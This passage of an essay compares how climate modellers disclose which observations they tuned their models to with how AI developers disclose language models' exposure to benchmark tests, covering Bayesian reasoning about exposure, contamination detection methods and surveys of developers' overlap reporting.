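Other kinds of double-counting are much worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. Some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If each unrelated pair had a 5% chance of looking significant, testing 100 of them would produce about five false discoveries on average. Someone who reported only the strongest correlations would have had something to report even if none of the links were real.

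Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected that Mayo applies different definitions of severity to these two cases. She asks whether a single hypothesis could fit the data if it were false when she discusses the SAT scores, but how often the whole search would produce an impressive result by mistake when she discusses the correlations. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (2008), Mayo replies that both versions express the same idea. Whether or not she is right, the second version is more useful for judging published AI scores. A developer may search through many checkpoints and settings, and a reader needs to know how often such a search would produce a score that high for a model that lacks the ability.

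Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more specific reason to distrust accommodation. Most data contain random errors, so even a good theory will not fit them perfectly. Someone who adjusts a theory until it fits very closely may have matched the errors as well as the underlying pattern. This overfitting makes the theory worse at predicting new data. A theory cannot have overfitted data that its author did not use, so a successful prediction is a sign that the author avoided overfitting.

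They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny bases her theory on the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before proposing hers. If a reader can examine both theories, Penny's prediction may not matter, because there are ways to check for overfitting directly. One is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

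log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k

Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already known, is defective only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting. One safeguard is to score a model on how closely it fits the data and subtract a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so that each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to justify it. But if the reader doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, the successful prediction made by Penny, the predictor in their example, is a reason to prefer her theory.

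Counting parameters works badly for modern AI models, which have billions of them. Some machine-learning models fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data well, which is called benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) notes that this is puzzling only on the assumption, built into the Akaike criterion, that simpler models generalize better. But Hitchcock and Sober's broader argument does not depend on that criterion. A developer can still check whether a model does as well on data that wasn't used to build it.

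In cross-validation, modellers fit a model to part of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat with different parts left out. Steele and Werndl, in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, argue that this method preserves part of the intuition in favour of use-novel data, but also show that a classical hypothesis test can use the same data for calibration and confirmation (double-counting). The statistical method therefore affects whether double-counting is acceptable, and a blanket ban would rule out some sound work.

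### Tuning that hides a fault in the model

In *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, Frisch (2014) defends a weak predictivism, the view that in some cases, including climate-model tuning, a successful prediction supports a model more than the data used to build it do. Frisch disagrees both with climate scientists who say that tuning data cannot help evaluate a model and with Steele and Werndl, who treat tuning as ordinary hypothesis testing. A second talk that year, *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, accepts that climate modellers cannot avoid tuning and presents several conditions under which prediction gives stronger support.

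Hourdin and colleagues note that tuning can compensate for faults elsewhere in a model, which may be one reason for the advantage. A model whose clouds reflect too little sunlight might still have a realistic energy balance because its makers changed another parameter until the total was right. If the model also reproduced a rainfall pattern that nobody had tuned for, and that the adjustment did not affect, compensation would be a less likely explanation for that match.

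In principle, Steele and Werndl's calculation already covers this. A Bayesian who included every way in which errors might cancel would see how weak the tuned match was, and would no longer need the distinction between prediction and accommodation. Frisch also formulates weak predictivism in Bayesian terms. But nobody can list all the compensating errors in a climate model. Someone who only reads about the model is even less able to, and has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the modellers used the observation.

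Prediction has a disadvantage too. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that scientists who accommodate data are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated them than those who predict them. Someone who has already announced a prediction has a motive to produce results that agree with it, whereas someone who starts with the data can adjust the theory instead. This matters more for AI developers than for most climate modellers because developers often evaluate their own models. A score on a new test is therefore less convincing if the developer also graded the test.

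### How exposure changes what a score shows

A worked example shows how much a reader can lose by not knowing about exposure. The reader first needs a specific claim to assess. Climate models all contain known errors, so, as Steele and Werndl point out, scientists can confirm only that a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as predicting the change in average surface temperature to within 0.5°C over the next fifty years under a given emission scenario. For an AI model, the claim might be that it can solve new mathematics problems of a certain kind.

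Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the model is able or not able to do this, and the developer then reports a high score on a benchmark of such problems. An able model has a 0.8 probability of a high score, whether or not it was exposed to the benchmark. A model that is not able has a 0.1 probability if it was unexposed and 0.7 if it was exposed. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others. From even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

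belief that the model is able = 0.8 / (0.8 + probability of a high score if it is not able)

| What the reader knows about exposure | Probability of a high score if the model is not able | Belief that it is able |
|---|---|---|
| The model was not exposed | 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89 |
| The model was exposed | 0.7 | 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 |
| Exposure is a coin-flip | 0.4 | 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 |

The exposed score still provides some evidence, raising the reader's belief from 0.50 to 0.53, whereas the null support thesis would wrongly allow no increase. The same score is much stronger evidence if the model was not exposed. A reader who knows nothing about exposure ends up at 0.67, which is too high if the model was exposed and too low if it wasn't, so a developer that kept its model away from the benchmark also loses by not saying so.

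The figure of 0.67 is below 0.71, the midpoint of 0.89 and 0.53, because exposed models get high scores more often. Seeing the high score therefore raises the probability of exposure from 0.50 to about 0.63.

The example assumes that able and unable models are equally likely to have been exposed, which may be false. Suppose 80% of unable models are exposed but only 20% of able ones, perhaps because developers of weak models are more tempted to train for the test. Whether a model was exposed would then itself be evidence of its ability. The reader's belief that the model is able would become 0.97 if it was known to be unexposed, 0.22 if it was known to be exposed, and 0.58 if the reader did not know. The link could also run the other way, because the most able models may have been trained on the largest collections of text, which are more likely to include the benchmark.

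The calculation is Bayesian, so Steele and Werndl should not object to it. They would let the reader use an exposed score as evidence. But the reader cannot calculate how strong that evidence is without knowing whether to use 0.1 or 0.7, and cannot learn that from the score.

Readers also need disclosure to heed the warning about counting evidence twice. A developer might choose a checkpoint because of its benchmark score, describe it as their most capable model yet, and then cite the score. A reader who doesn't know how the developer chose the checkpoint might count the description and the score as two separate pieces of evidence.

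### What a yes or no leaves out

A developer could disclose exposure by answering yes or no for each cited metric. That would be better than silence, but it would not show how strongly the data constrained the model, because the developer would truthfully answer "yes" whether one question in a thousand had leaked into the training data or the model had memorized every answer. The worked example's figure of 0.7 represents a large effect of exposure. If only one question in a thousand had leaked, the chance of a high score from a model that lacks the ability might rise from 0.10 to 0.11, and the reader's belief that the model is able would be 0.88. If the model had memorized every answer, that chance might be 0.8, the same as an able model's, and the score would leave the reader's belief at 0.50.

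Climate modellers face the same problem when they describe their tuning targets. A group that says it tuned to satellite measurements of radiation might have matched one global average or a detailed map. If it set one parameter to match one average, most of the map could still serve as a test, except where the adjustment also changed the pattern. If it adjusted twenty parameters to reproduce the whole map, much less would be left to test. Worrall's sodium lamp is an example of the favourable case, since one measurement fixes the wavelength and several other experiments can then check it.

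Targets also vary in importance. The 2014 survey of modelling centres asked how important each metric was, which is more informative than asking only whether they used it. One group may reject every version of its model that misses the observed extent of sea ice, while another checks sea ice once and changes nothing. The first group's model was bound to match the observations, even though both groups had seen them.

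The best way to show how strongly the data constrained a model is to show what would have happened otherwise. IPSL's plot of ice fall speeds does this and helps answer Worrall's question about whether the tuning was necessary. An AI developer could similarly report the scores of all the checkpoints it considered, or a score on fresh questions of equal difficulty.

Even detailed disclosure has limits, as a debate about preregistration shows. Scientists preregister a study by publishing their plan before they carry it out. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends this practice, arguing that it lets others judge how severely the study tested its prediction. Rubin (2025) discusses two cases in which preregistration does not make that judgement easier. An account of a model's exposure to a test could fail in the same way. A developer might list every dataset and checkpoint, and a reader might still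 be unable to estimate how well a model without the tested ability would have scored after the same exposure.

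## Whether twentieth-century warming is a test or a target

Hourdin and colleagues describe "twentieth-century warming", meaning the warming since the start of the industrial era, as a de facto litmus test for climate models. But some modelling centres aim to match it, some refuse to consider it while developing a model, and others let it influence them in ways that are hard to describe. Several have published detailed accounts, so this is a good case for checking whether disclosure lets a reader tell if the warming was used as a target or a test.

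### How two very different models can match the same warming

Hourdin and colleagues approximate the warming under a gradually increasing forcing as

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here ΔT is the change in global mean surface temperature and F is the forcing, in W/m². The deep-ocean heat uptake efficiency, κ, measures how much heat the deep ocean absorbs for each degree of surface warming. The feedback parameter, λ, measures how the planet's net energy gain changes with each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet loses more energy to space. If λ is close to zero, the planet has to warm a lot to restore its energy balance.

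λ therefore also determines the equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the surface eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The sensitivity is roughly the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by −λ.

In climate models, λ ranges from −0.6 to −1.8 W/m² per degree and κ from about 0.5 to 1.2. The average of κ − λ is about 2, and the forcing in 2003 was about 1.7 W/m², so the formula gives a warming of 0.85 K. The table compares two imaginary models that produce this warming with the same κ, 0.7, but with values of λ at opposite ends of the range. Both use 3.7 W/m² as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

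| | Sensitive model | Less sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| λ (W/m² per K) | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| κ − λ (W/m² per K) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Forcing needed for 0.85 K of warming (W/m²) | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity (K) | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Further warming if forcing rises by another 2 W/m² (K) | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Someone who compared only the historical warming could not tell these models apart, although one has three times the sensitivity of the other.

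The forcing can differ this much because scientists know the effect of greenhouse gases fairly well but are much less certain about aerosols, the small particles in air pollution. Aerosols reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, which offsets some of the warming. If greenhouse gases contribute about 3 W/m², aerosols and other influences would have to cancel about 1.9 W/m² in the sensitive model and 0.9 W/m² in the other. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that aerosol cooling has changed little since the 1970s and is unlikely to keep growing, because governments are trying to clean up the air. Greenhouse gases will therefore dominate future warming, and the error that helped the sensitive model match the past will no longer offset its high sensitivity.

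### What a correlation between models can reveal

*Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* (Kiehl, 2007) found signs of this compensation in real models. The total forcing from human activity differed between models by a factor of two, largely because aerosol forcing varied threefold, and models with higher sensitivity tended to have lower forcing. As a result, their simulated warming varied less than it otherwise would have. Hourdin and colleagues think some groups may have tuned to the historical record, deliberately or not, though they note that other researchers have proposed different explanations.

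Schmidt and colleagues are more sceptical. They give the correlation between sensitivity and aerosol forcing as 0.24 in CMIP3, the generation of models from the mid-2000s, and 0.19 in CMIP5, and consider both too low to show that modellers generally tune. They also argue that forcing and sensitivity must trade off in models that simulate the historical record accurately, whether or not anyone tuned them. The formula implies that among models that warmed by 0.85 K, the more sensitive ones will generally have lower forcing.

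This second argument works less well for a whole generation of models. If nearly all of them matched the record, something must have kept out those that did not, and the obvious candidate is the modellers' own choices. But the warming simulated by the CMIP5 models varied widely, which Schmidt and colleagues take as evidence that groups had not generally rejected models for missing the record. Kiehl's finding is therefore weak evidence that tuning to the record was common. It also cannot show whether a particular centre tuned to the record, and even a correlation of zero would not rule that out. A user has to rely on the centre's own account.

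### What the centres said they did

In the 2014 survey of 23 modelling centres, 35% rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30% said they would not consider it at all. About a fifth used simulations of the twentieth century when adjusting parameters. According to Hourdin and colleagues, modellers are polarized over whether to tune to this warming. Some want to save the temperature record for an independent evaluation, and others think ignoring such a valuable observation would be wasteful.

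Schmidt and colleagues asked this question of six American centres. Their table, shown here in part from the final revised manuscript, adds footnotes to four of the centres' answers:

| Centre | Historical temperature trend | Present-day energy imbalance | Aerosol forcing as a tunable parameter | Footnote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy (DOE) | Yes | 0.5–1.0 W/m² | Below 1.5 W/m² | The present day has to be warmer than pre-industrial times |
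| Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) | No | Yes, below 1.0 W/m² | No | Sensitivity and forcing were jointly constrained with respect to the previous model |
| NASA Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) | No | No | Yes/No | Set only in simulations that do not calculate atmospheric composition interactively |
| NASA Global Modeling and Assimilation Office (GMAO) | No | No | No | None |
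| National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) | Yes/No | 0.5–1.0 W/m² | Below 1.5 W/m² | The trend was a necessary criterion for an earlier model, CCSM4, but not specifically tuned for |
| National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) | No | No | No | None |

DOE's "Yes" suggests more tuning than its footnote describes. The footnote requires only that the model be warmer under the conditions of 2000 than under those of 1850, so a model with half or twice the observed warming could pass. DOE also adjusts the effect of aerosols on clouds if it seems too strong to be consistent with historical warming. Schmidt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the six centres used the temperature trend directly as a tuning target, which is hard to reconcile with DOE's "Yes" without the footnote.

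GFDL's "No" has the opposite problem. While developing the atmosphere of its CM3 model, GFDL used the previous model's ratio of forcing to sensitivity as a target, because that model had simulated historical temperatures reasonably well. The temperature record therefore influenced CM3 through its predecessor, although nobody adjusted CM3 to the record itself. That influence did not guarantee a match with the record. GFDL chose a version with a ratio about 15% lower than the previous model's, and the finished CM3 warmed less than observed, whereas its predecessor had warmed more.

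NCAR's answer is harder to classify because NCAR did not explicitly try to tune CCSM4 to the warming trend, but still used a "reasonable" trend as its main measure of success. If the model had to have a reasonable trend to be acceptable, its match with the record was partly a condition of its release.

Some of these details are in the paper only because a reviewer kept asking. In Schmidt and colleagues' *Response to Second Review* (2017), the reviewer asked what physical basis GFDL had for keeping the ratio, and the authors added the explanation about the previous model. The reviewer also asked whether NCAR's statement that it did not "fine-tune" the trend meant no tuning or only no fine tuning, and the authors changed it to say that NCAR did not explicitly tune for the trend. In the same revision, DOE's entry for aerosol forcing changed from "Yes" to a limit of 1.5 W/m². The vaguer versions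 would probably have remained in a questionnaire if no one had followed up on the answers.

One revision removed a useful statement that GFDL had rejected configurations with a ratio far below the previous model's. The revised text states only which configuration GFDL selected, so readers no longer learn directly that it discarded others because of this target.

### When a test becomes a target

The table's column on energy imbalance shows a less obvious way that recent warming can influence a model. The Earth currently absorbs slightly more energy than it emits, and most of the excess goes into the ocean. Before about 2004, measurements of ocean heat were too inaccurate for modellers to tune to a specific imbalance, so Schmidt and colleagues regard comparisons from that time between simulated and observed imbalance as valid tests. Once the measurements improved, DOE, GFDL and NCAR began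 using the imbalance as a target. Schmidt and colleagues warned that the comparison might no longer be a valid test for many CMIP6 simulations.

Tuning to the present imbalance constrains historical warming less than one might expect. GFDL's atmosphere model had an imbalance of 0.8 W/m² for 1981–2000 when run with observed sea temperatures, but the coupled model averaged 0.4 W/m² over the same period. GISS got 1.25 W/m² when it prescribed sea temperatures that varied from year to year, and 1.74 W/m² when it prescribed a ten-year average with constant forcing. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that with imperfect models and imperfectly known forcings, the target leaves considerable freedom in the simulated history.

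### The same present with a different past

GFDL had direct evidence of this freedom. In *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model* (2013), Golaz, Horowitz and Levy changed uncertain cloud parameters in CM3 to build two alternative versions that kept the desired radiation balance. They then simulated 1860 to 2005 with each version.

The three versions simulated almost the same climate for 1981–2000 but very different warming over the twentieth century. Aerosols caused the difference by giving water vapour more particles to condense on, so polluted clouds contain more and smaller droplets and reflect more sunlight. The strength of this effect in CM3 depends heavily on how large the droplets have to be before they start turning into rain. Golaz and colleagues found that the effect of aerosols on clouds differed by as much as 1.2 W/m² across the versions, more than the difference in forcing between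 the two imaginary models above.

The warmer version, CM3w, matched the temperature record best, but Hourdin and colleagues point out that it used a threshold droplet size smaller than observations support. Golaz and colleagues considered both alternatives plausible. A centre that cared most about the historical record could have chosen CM3w and published a more accurate simulation with a less realistic cloud process. GFDL ran these experiments only after freezing CM3, and the version it submitted to CMIP5 warmed too little.

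The experiments also suggest that historical warming can be a real test. GFDL's present-day targets did not determine how much CM3 would warm, so the model could fail to match the historical record, and it did. If a model tuned in the same way matched the record, that would be some evidence in its favor, unless its developers had compared several versions like these and kept the one that matched best.

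### How a model can fit the record without anyone tuning it

Hourdin and colleagues describe several ways a modeling group can make this kind of choice. Besides choosing between schemes by their results, a group may stop changing a sensitive parameter once the warming looks right, or decide to work on a scheme because it suspects that the scheme makes the sensitivity too high. It may also include or omit a whole process, such as the interaction between aerosols and clouds.

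Mauritsen and Roeckner admit to two of these at their own institute. When the Max Planck Institute prepared its CMIP5 model, it decided not to change parameters that the modellers thought would alter cloud feedbacks. For a long time it also saw little reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the model's historical warming seemed reasonable without them.

A centre can tune a model to twentieth-century warming without simulating the century. It can estimate the model's forcing and sensitivity from short atmosphere-only runs, then use its experience with earlier versions to judge which values should produce the observed warming. GFDL's ratio worked this way. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it ran no historical simulations during development, even if the warming record had shaped the model.

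Rejected models are the hardest to detect. Mauritsen and Roeckner estimated how climate sensitivities would be distributed if development choices affected forcing and feedback at random. This should occasionally produce a very sensitive model, but CMIP3 and CMIP5 contained fewer of these than expected. Modellers may have discarded them, there may have been too few models to expect a smooth distribution, or the assumption of random variation may be wrong. Mauritsen and Roeckner's own experience with a very sensitive version makes it more plausible that modellers discard such models, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from it how common this is.

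Writing on the blog julesandjames, the journal editor who handled Schmidt and colleagues' paper was sure that modellers do not keep rerunning the twentieth-century simulation and changing parameters until the result matches observations. But the editor had seen some groups run it early, get a poor result, and redesign part of the model. The editor preferred the view of Isaac Held, a leading climate modeller, that the way groups construct and evaluate models probably builds in the warming to some extent. Even so, the editor thought "untuned" might be close enough to the truth, because such tuning is limited and the models don't match the observations especially well.

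That summary is fair for the field as a whole, but any one model could deserve almost no credit for matching the warming record, or nearly full credit.

### A model that its makers openly tuned to the record

The Max Planck Institute's next model, MPI-ESM1.2, is the clearest case of disclosure. In 2013, the modellers corrected several programming errors in its atmosphere component and found that the estimated climate sensitivity had doubled from 3.5 K to about 7 K. In the corrected version, low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, disappeared quickly as the climate warmed. The previous model had already warmed more than observed, so the new one was bound to match the observed warming even less well.

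Mauritsen and Roeckner explain that the group did not want to bring back the errors and had no plans at the time to add aerosol cooling. They therefore decided to match the temperature record by reducing the model's sensitivity to about 3 K. At one point they discussed rejecting any sensitivity above 4 K, and they would probably have refused one below 2 K.

Measuring sensitivity in the usual way takes a 150-year simulation with quadrupled carbon dioxide, on top of the time the coupled model needs to settle down. The modellers used a shortcut. They ran the atmosphere model for about ten years with normal sea temperatures and again with the sea surface 4 K warmer, and calculated λ from the change in the energy balance. They then estimated

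new sensitivity ≈ old sensitivity × (old λ / new λ)

Both runs could finish overnight. In the corrected model, λ was about half its old value, which is how they arrived at 7 K.

The most effective remedy was to increase how much air shallow convective clouds exchange with their surroundings. But the sensitivity later rose again to nearly 5 K, and a full simulation confirmed 4.8 K. Other adjustments lowered it but left the Arctic sea ice too thin and tropical land too dry. After further work on low clouds, the group reached an acceptable compromise with a sensitivity of about 2.8 K. The paper's supporting information includes the modellers' notes on the settings and feedback in each experiment, so readers can follow the failed attempts as well as the final choice.

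The average of 100 historical simulations with a version of the tuned model closely follows the observed long-term warming, and the observed temperature only occasionally falls outside the simulated range. But because the modellers chose the model's sensitivity to produce this match, 2.8 K is not an independent estimate of the real climate's sensitivity.

The match still provides a little evidence about the rest of the model. The modellers aimed for a sensitivity that experience suggested would work, but they did not calculate exactly how much historical warming it would produce. The warming could still have come out wrong if, for example, the ocean had absorbed far too much heat. The closeness of the match deserves less credit, because random variation in the climate can change a century's warming by about 0.1 K in either direction. Hourdin and colleagues note that a model therefore does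 not need to match the record more closely than that.

### What remains to be tested

After tuning a model to the total warming, modellers can still test whether it gets the timing right. Mauritsen and Roeckner estimated what would have happened if they had kept the sensitivity at 7 K, using a much simpler model with one layer for the surface and upper ocean and another for the deep ocean. With unchanged aerosols, the simpler model warmed about 0.5 K more than observed. When they strengthened the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m², the total warming became realistic, but the simulated climate was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

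The timing of temperature changes reveals the compensation because aerosol cooling increased until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse gas forcing kept rising. The model cools too much in mid-century and then warms too fast. Mauritsen and Roeckner report similar behaviour in several CMIP6 models with high sensitivity. The energy imbalance would have been much less useful for distinguishing the two cases. For 2011 it was 0.76 W/m² with the standard settings and 0.80 W/m² with high sensitivity and strong aerosols.

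The makers of GFDL's later model CM4.0 found a fault by looking at its components, even though the model matched the total warming. According to Mauritsen and Roeckner, GFDL had by then begun to consider the temperature record when tuning both aerosol forcing and sensitivity. Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020) found that CM4.0's historical warming and heat uptake are consistent with observations, but concluded that the model is too sensitive to greenhouse gases and that an excessive response to aerosols and land-use change had offset this.

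Hourdin and colleagues suggest exploiting this deliberately. Modellers could build versions with extremely high or low sensitivity, adjust the aerosols until each version matches the total warming, and then test them on other evidence, such as mid-century temperatures or the climate of the last ice age. If a version failed these tests, that would help rule out its sensitivity. This works only if the testers know exactly which part of the record the modellers have already used.

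A group that tuned its model to twentieth-century warming needs to say whether it aimed for the total rise, its timing, or only a positive trend, and whether it adjusted the forcing, the sensitivity, or both.

### Whether users acted on the disclosures

These details matter most when researchers combine models. Researchers increasingly give more weight to models that match observations well, or leave out those that don't. Schmidt and colleagues warn that if only some groups have tuned for the chosen observation, selecting or weighting models this way favours those groups' models without necessarily producing better physics or predictions. In the example at the start of this section, weighting by total warming would give both imaginary models the same weight, although they project very different futures.

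Studies that try to detect human influence on the climate are less vulnerable to tuning. The IPCC (2007) explained in its fourth assessment that these studies scale each simulated pattern of response up or down until the combination best fits the observations. If a model's forcing or sensitivity is too large, the scaling should correct for it, as long as the pattern in space and time is right. Users of this method therefore have less need to know whether someone tuned the size of the warming, but they would want to know about tuning that affected the pattern.

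The problem is more serious when researchers use past warming to narrow projections. The IPCC did this in its sixth assessment in 2021, combining model projections with constraints based on simulated past warming and with a separate assessment of climate sensitivity. If a model was tuned to the warming record, meeting such a constraint may be little evidence that its projections are accurate. Using only the warming since the 1970s should reduce the risk from aerosol compensation, because aerosol cooling changed little over that period, but it would not help if modellers had also tuned to recent decades.

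It is unclear how far users have separated tuned from untuned models. In 2017, Hourdin and colleagues complained that comparisons of many models often ignored tuning. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether a closely matching model should count for more because it is realistic or for less because its makers fitted it, but they offered no rule. Both papers predate the full account of MPI-ESM1.2 and most of the CMIP6 results, so they are poor evidence of what users did later. *Are general circulation models obsolete?* (2022) credits recent efforts with documenting tuning, which the literature had often described poorly, but better documentation does not show that anyone changed an analysis because of it.

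The clearest uses of tuning records so far come from people who build models. Mauritsen and Roeckner used their own records to investigate which clouds control sensitivity and whether aerosols could have produced the same match to observed warming. They had the notes, the code and years of experience with the model. An outside researcher comparing dozens of models would have to find a separate paper for each and decide whether "not explicitly tuned" at one centre meant the same as "monitored" at another.

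## Training on test questions or on tasks like them

Climate modellers know which observations they looked at, even if they describe this vaguely. The developer of a large language model may not know whether the model learned from a test, because nobody has read all the training data. The kind of exposure also matters, because a score from a model that memorized a benchmark's answers supports different claims from a score from one that only practised answering multiple-choice questions.

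### From copied questions to familiar formats

The table orders training exposure by how closely the training material resembles the test.

| What the model trained on | What its score no longer tests independently | What its score may still test |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own questions and answers | Whether it can solve new problems like these | Whether it can recall the answers |
| Paraphrases or translations of them | Whether it can solve new problems like these | Whether it recognizes a question in other words |
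| Published solutions or discussions | Whether it can find a solution by itself | Whether it can apply a solution it has read |
| New problems modelled on the test | Whether it has the broader skill that the test stands for | Whether it can solve new problems of the same design |
| Other tasks in the same format | Whether it knows or reasons more than a model with less practice | Whether it can do the task |

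A model trained on problems that imitate a mathematics test may have become better at solving such problems. If so, its score is fair evidence that it can solve them, but poor evidence of general mathematical ability.

Training material that is closer to the test questions does not always inflate scores more. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that copied questions, paraphrases, source documents and online discussions inflate scores by different mechanisms and by different amounts.

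*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) orders the ways a model can be exposed to a test by which remedy fails to stop them. Keeping a test private stops its questions from leaking in any wording. It doesn't help if the model has read the medical case reports the questions were based on, or has learned the outcome of an event the test asks it to predict. It also doesn't help if the questions are new but follow a familiar pattern.

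### Models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four public base models, which have only been pretrained, keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to produce the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, although none of them was in its input. In one programming problem, it reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble".

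The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. By this measure, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

They then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to 3.7%. The correction can also be too lenient, because it misses any item that a model learned from but did not reproduce.

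Training on paraphrased test questions can raise a model's score nearly as much as training on exact copies. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded questions raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4, and the usual filters did not detect those questions. Solutions can also remain in the training data after a developer has deleted the questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) reports that the material exact matching fails to remove includes fragments of solutions, records of discussions and text generated by other models.

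### How developers look for overlap

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines train-test overlap as the extent to which the test data appear in the training data. Developers usually measure it by searching for shared n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. If a test question and a training document share a long enough sequence, the document probably contains the question.

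*Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a variant based on characters. It cuts each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at every word, and calculates

η = number of strings found in the training text / total number of strings

A question is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. If a question yields 40 strings and 34 of them appear in the training text, η is 85% and the question is dirty. If the training text contained only a paraphrase of the question, perhaps two strings would match, and the question would count as clean at 5%.

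The result depends on how long a match must be. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open models, required a match of eight tokens instead of its tool's default of five. OpenAI used 13-word sequences for GPT-3 and 50-character strings for GPT-4. Requiring a shorter match finds more leaked questions but also more coincidences. Zhang and colleagues found matches on the alphabet written out as a list and on a stock phrase from a law school admissions test, "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the".

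Searching for longer sequences misses more, and no setting reliably catches a translation or a thorough paraphrase. *K2-Horizon* describes scanning all the training data and removing matches for the 18 benchmarks it reports, but states that the scan won't find paraphrased or translated items.

A search for overlap can also fail because it leaves out the relevant data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its developers had skipped one collection of logic problems because they assumed they used it only for testing. When they checked, 175 of their 450 logic questions shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. Removing these questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the model.

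More sensitive searches are possible. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the developers used similarity measures to shortlist training examples that might match a benchmark question, then had a language model judge each pair. They removed 20,671 examples from the later-stage training data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

### Nine of thirty developers reported overlap

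For each of 30 developers, Zhang and colleagues assessed the latest flagship model for which the developer had published benchmark results before September 2024. They read the papers, technical reports and web pages about each model and searched them for terms such as "contamination" and "overlap". A developer scored 1 if it had released its training data, or if it had reported overlap for its published benchmarks in enough detail and explained its method. Otherwise it scored 0. The researchers invited every developer that scored 0 to dispute the score or supply more information, and this produced new information about three models.

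Nine models scored 1. Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2 did so because their training data were open, so anyone could measure the overlap. GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple's models did so because their developers had published an analysis. Apple qualified by describing how it had filtered benchmark questions out of its data in advance. Google scored 0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro because it gave too little detail about its method, and the remaining 20 developers had published no analysis.

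The standard was lenient because Zhang and colleagues did not judge the quality of a developer's method. They gave GPT-4 a score of 1 but also cite it as a warning. OpenAI had reported strong results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and claimed that there was no contamination. In a later test, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. Ten problems are a small sample, but it is hard to explain why GPT-4 failed on all the newer problems unless it had some exposure to the old ones.

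Zhang and colleagues ask developers who report results on a public test to publish overlap statistics, release their training data, or both. Each developer would cover only the tests it cites and could use its own method to measure overlap. Zhang and colleagues compare this to expecting statisticians to publish confidence intervals. They avoid the word "contamination" because overlap is not always a fault and readers mainly need to know about it to interpret a score.

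Zhang and colleagues had tried something more ambitious, a common protocol with shared tools so that readers could compare overlap between models. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the researchers attribute to a lack of incentives for transparency. Voluntary reporting has continued, as *K2-Horizon* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* show, but each uses its own method.

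### Practice problems modelled on the test

Overlap statistics become less informative further down the table. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", problems worded differently from a test question but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Some duplicates are accidental. For example, many people have written exercises about flattening a nested list.

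The researchers examined all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and 1% of its pretraining data. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in this data, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. They then applied published filtering methods, including those for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

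Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%, nearly the same as on the half used for training. Accuracy on a different set of detective stories stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalization, because the model improved on the benchmark but not on a related task.

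The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other detective stories, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. The benefit did transfer from MBPP to HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. A developer that trains on imitations of a test should therefore report results on a second test of the same skill, preferably one on which the model already does better than chance.

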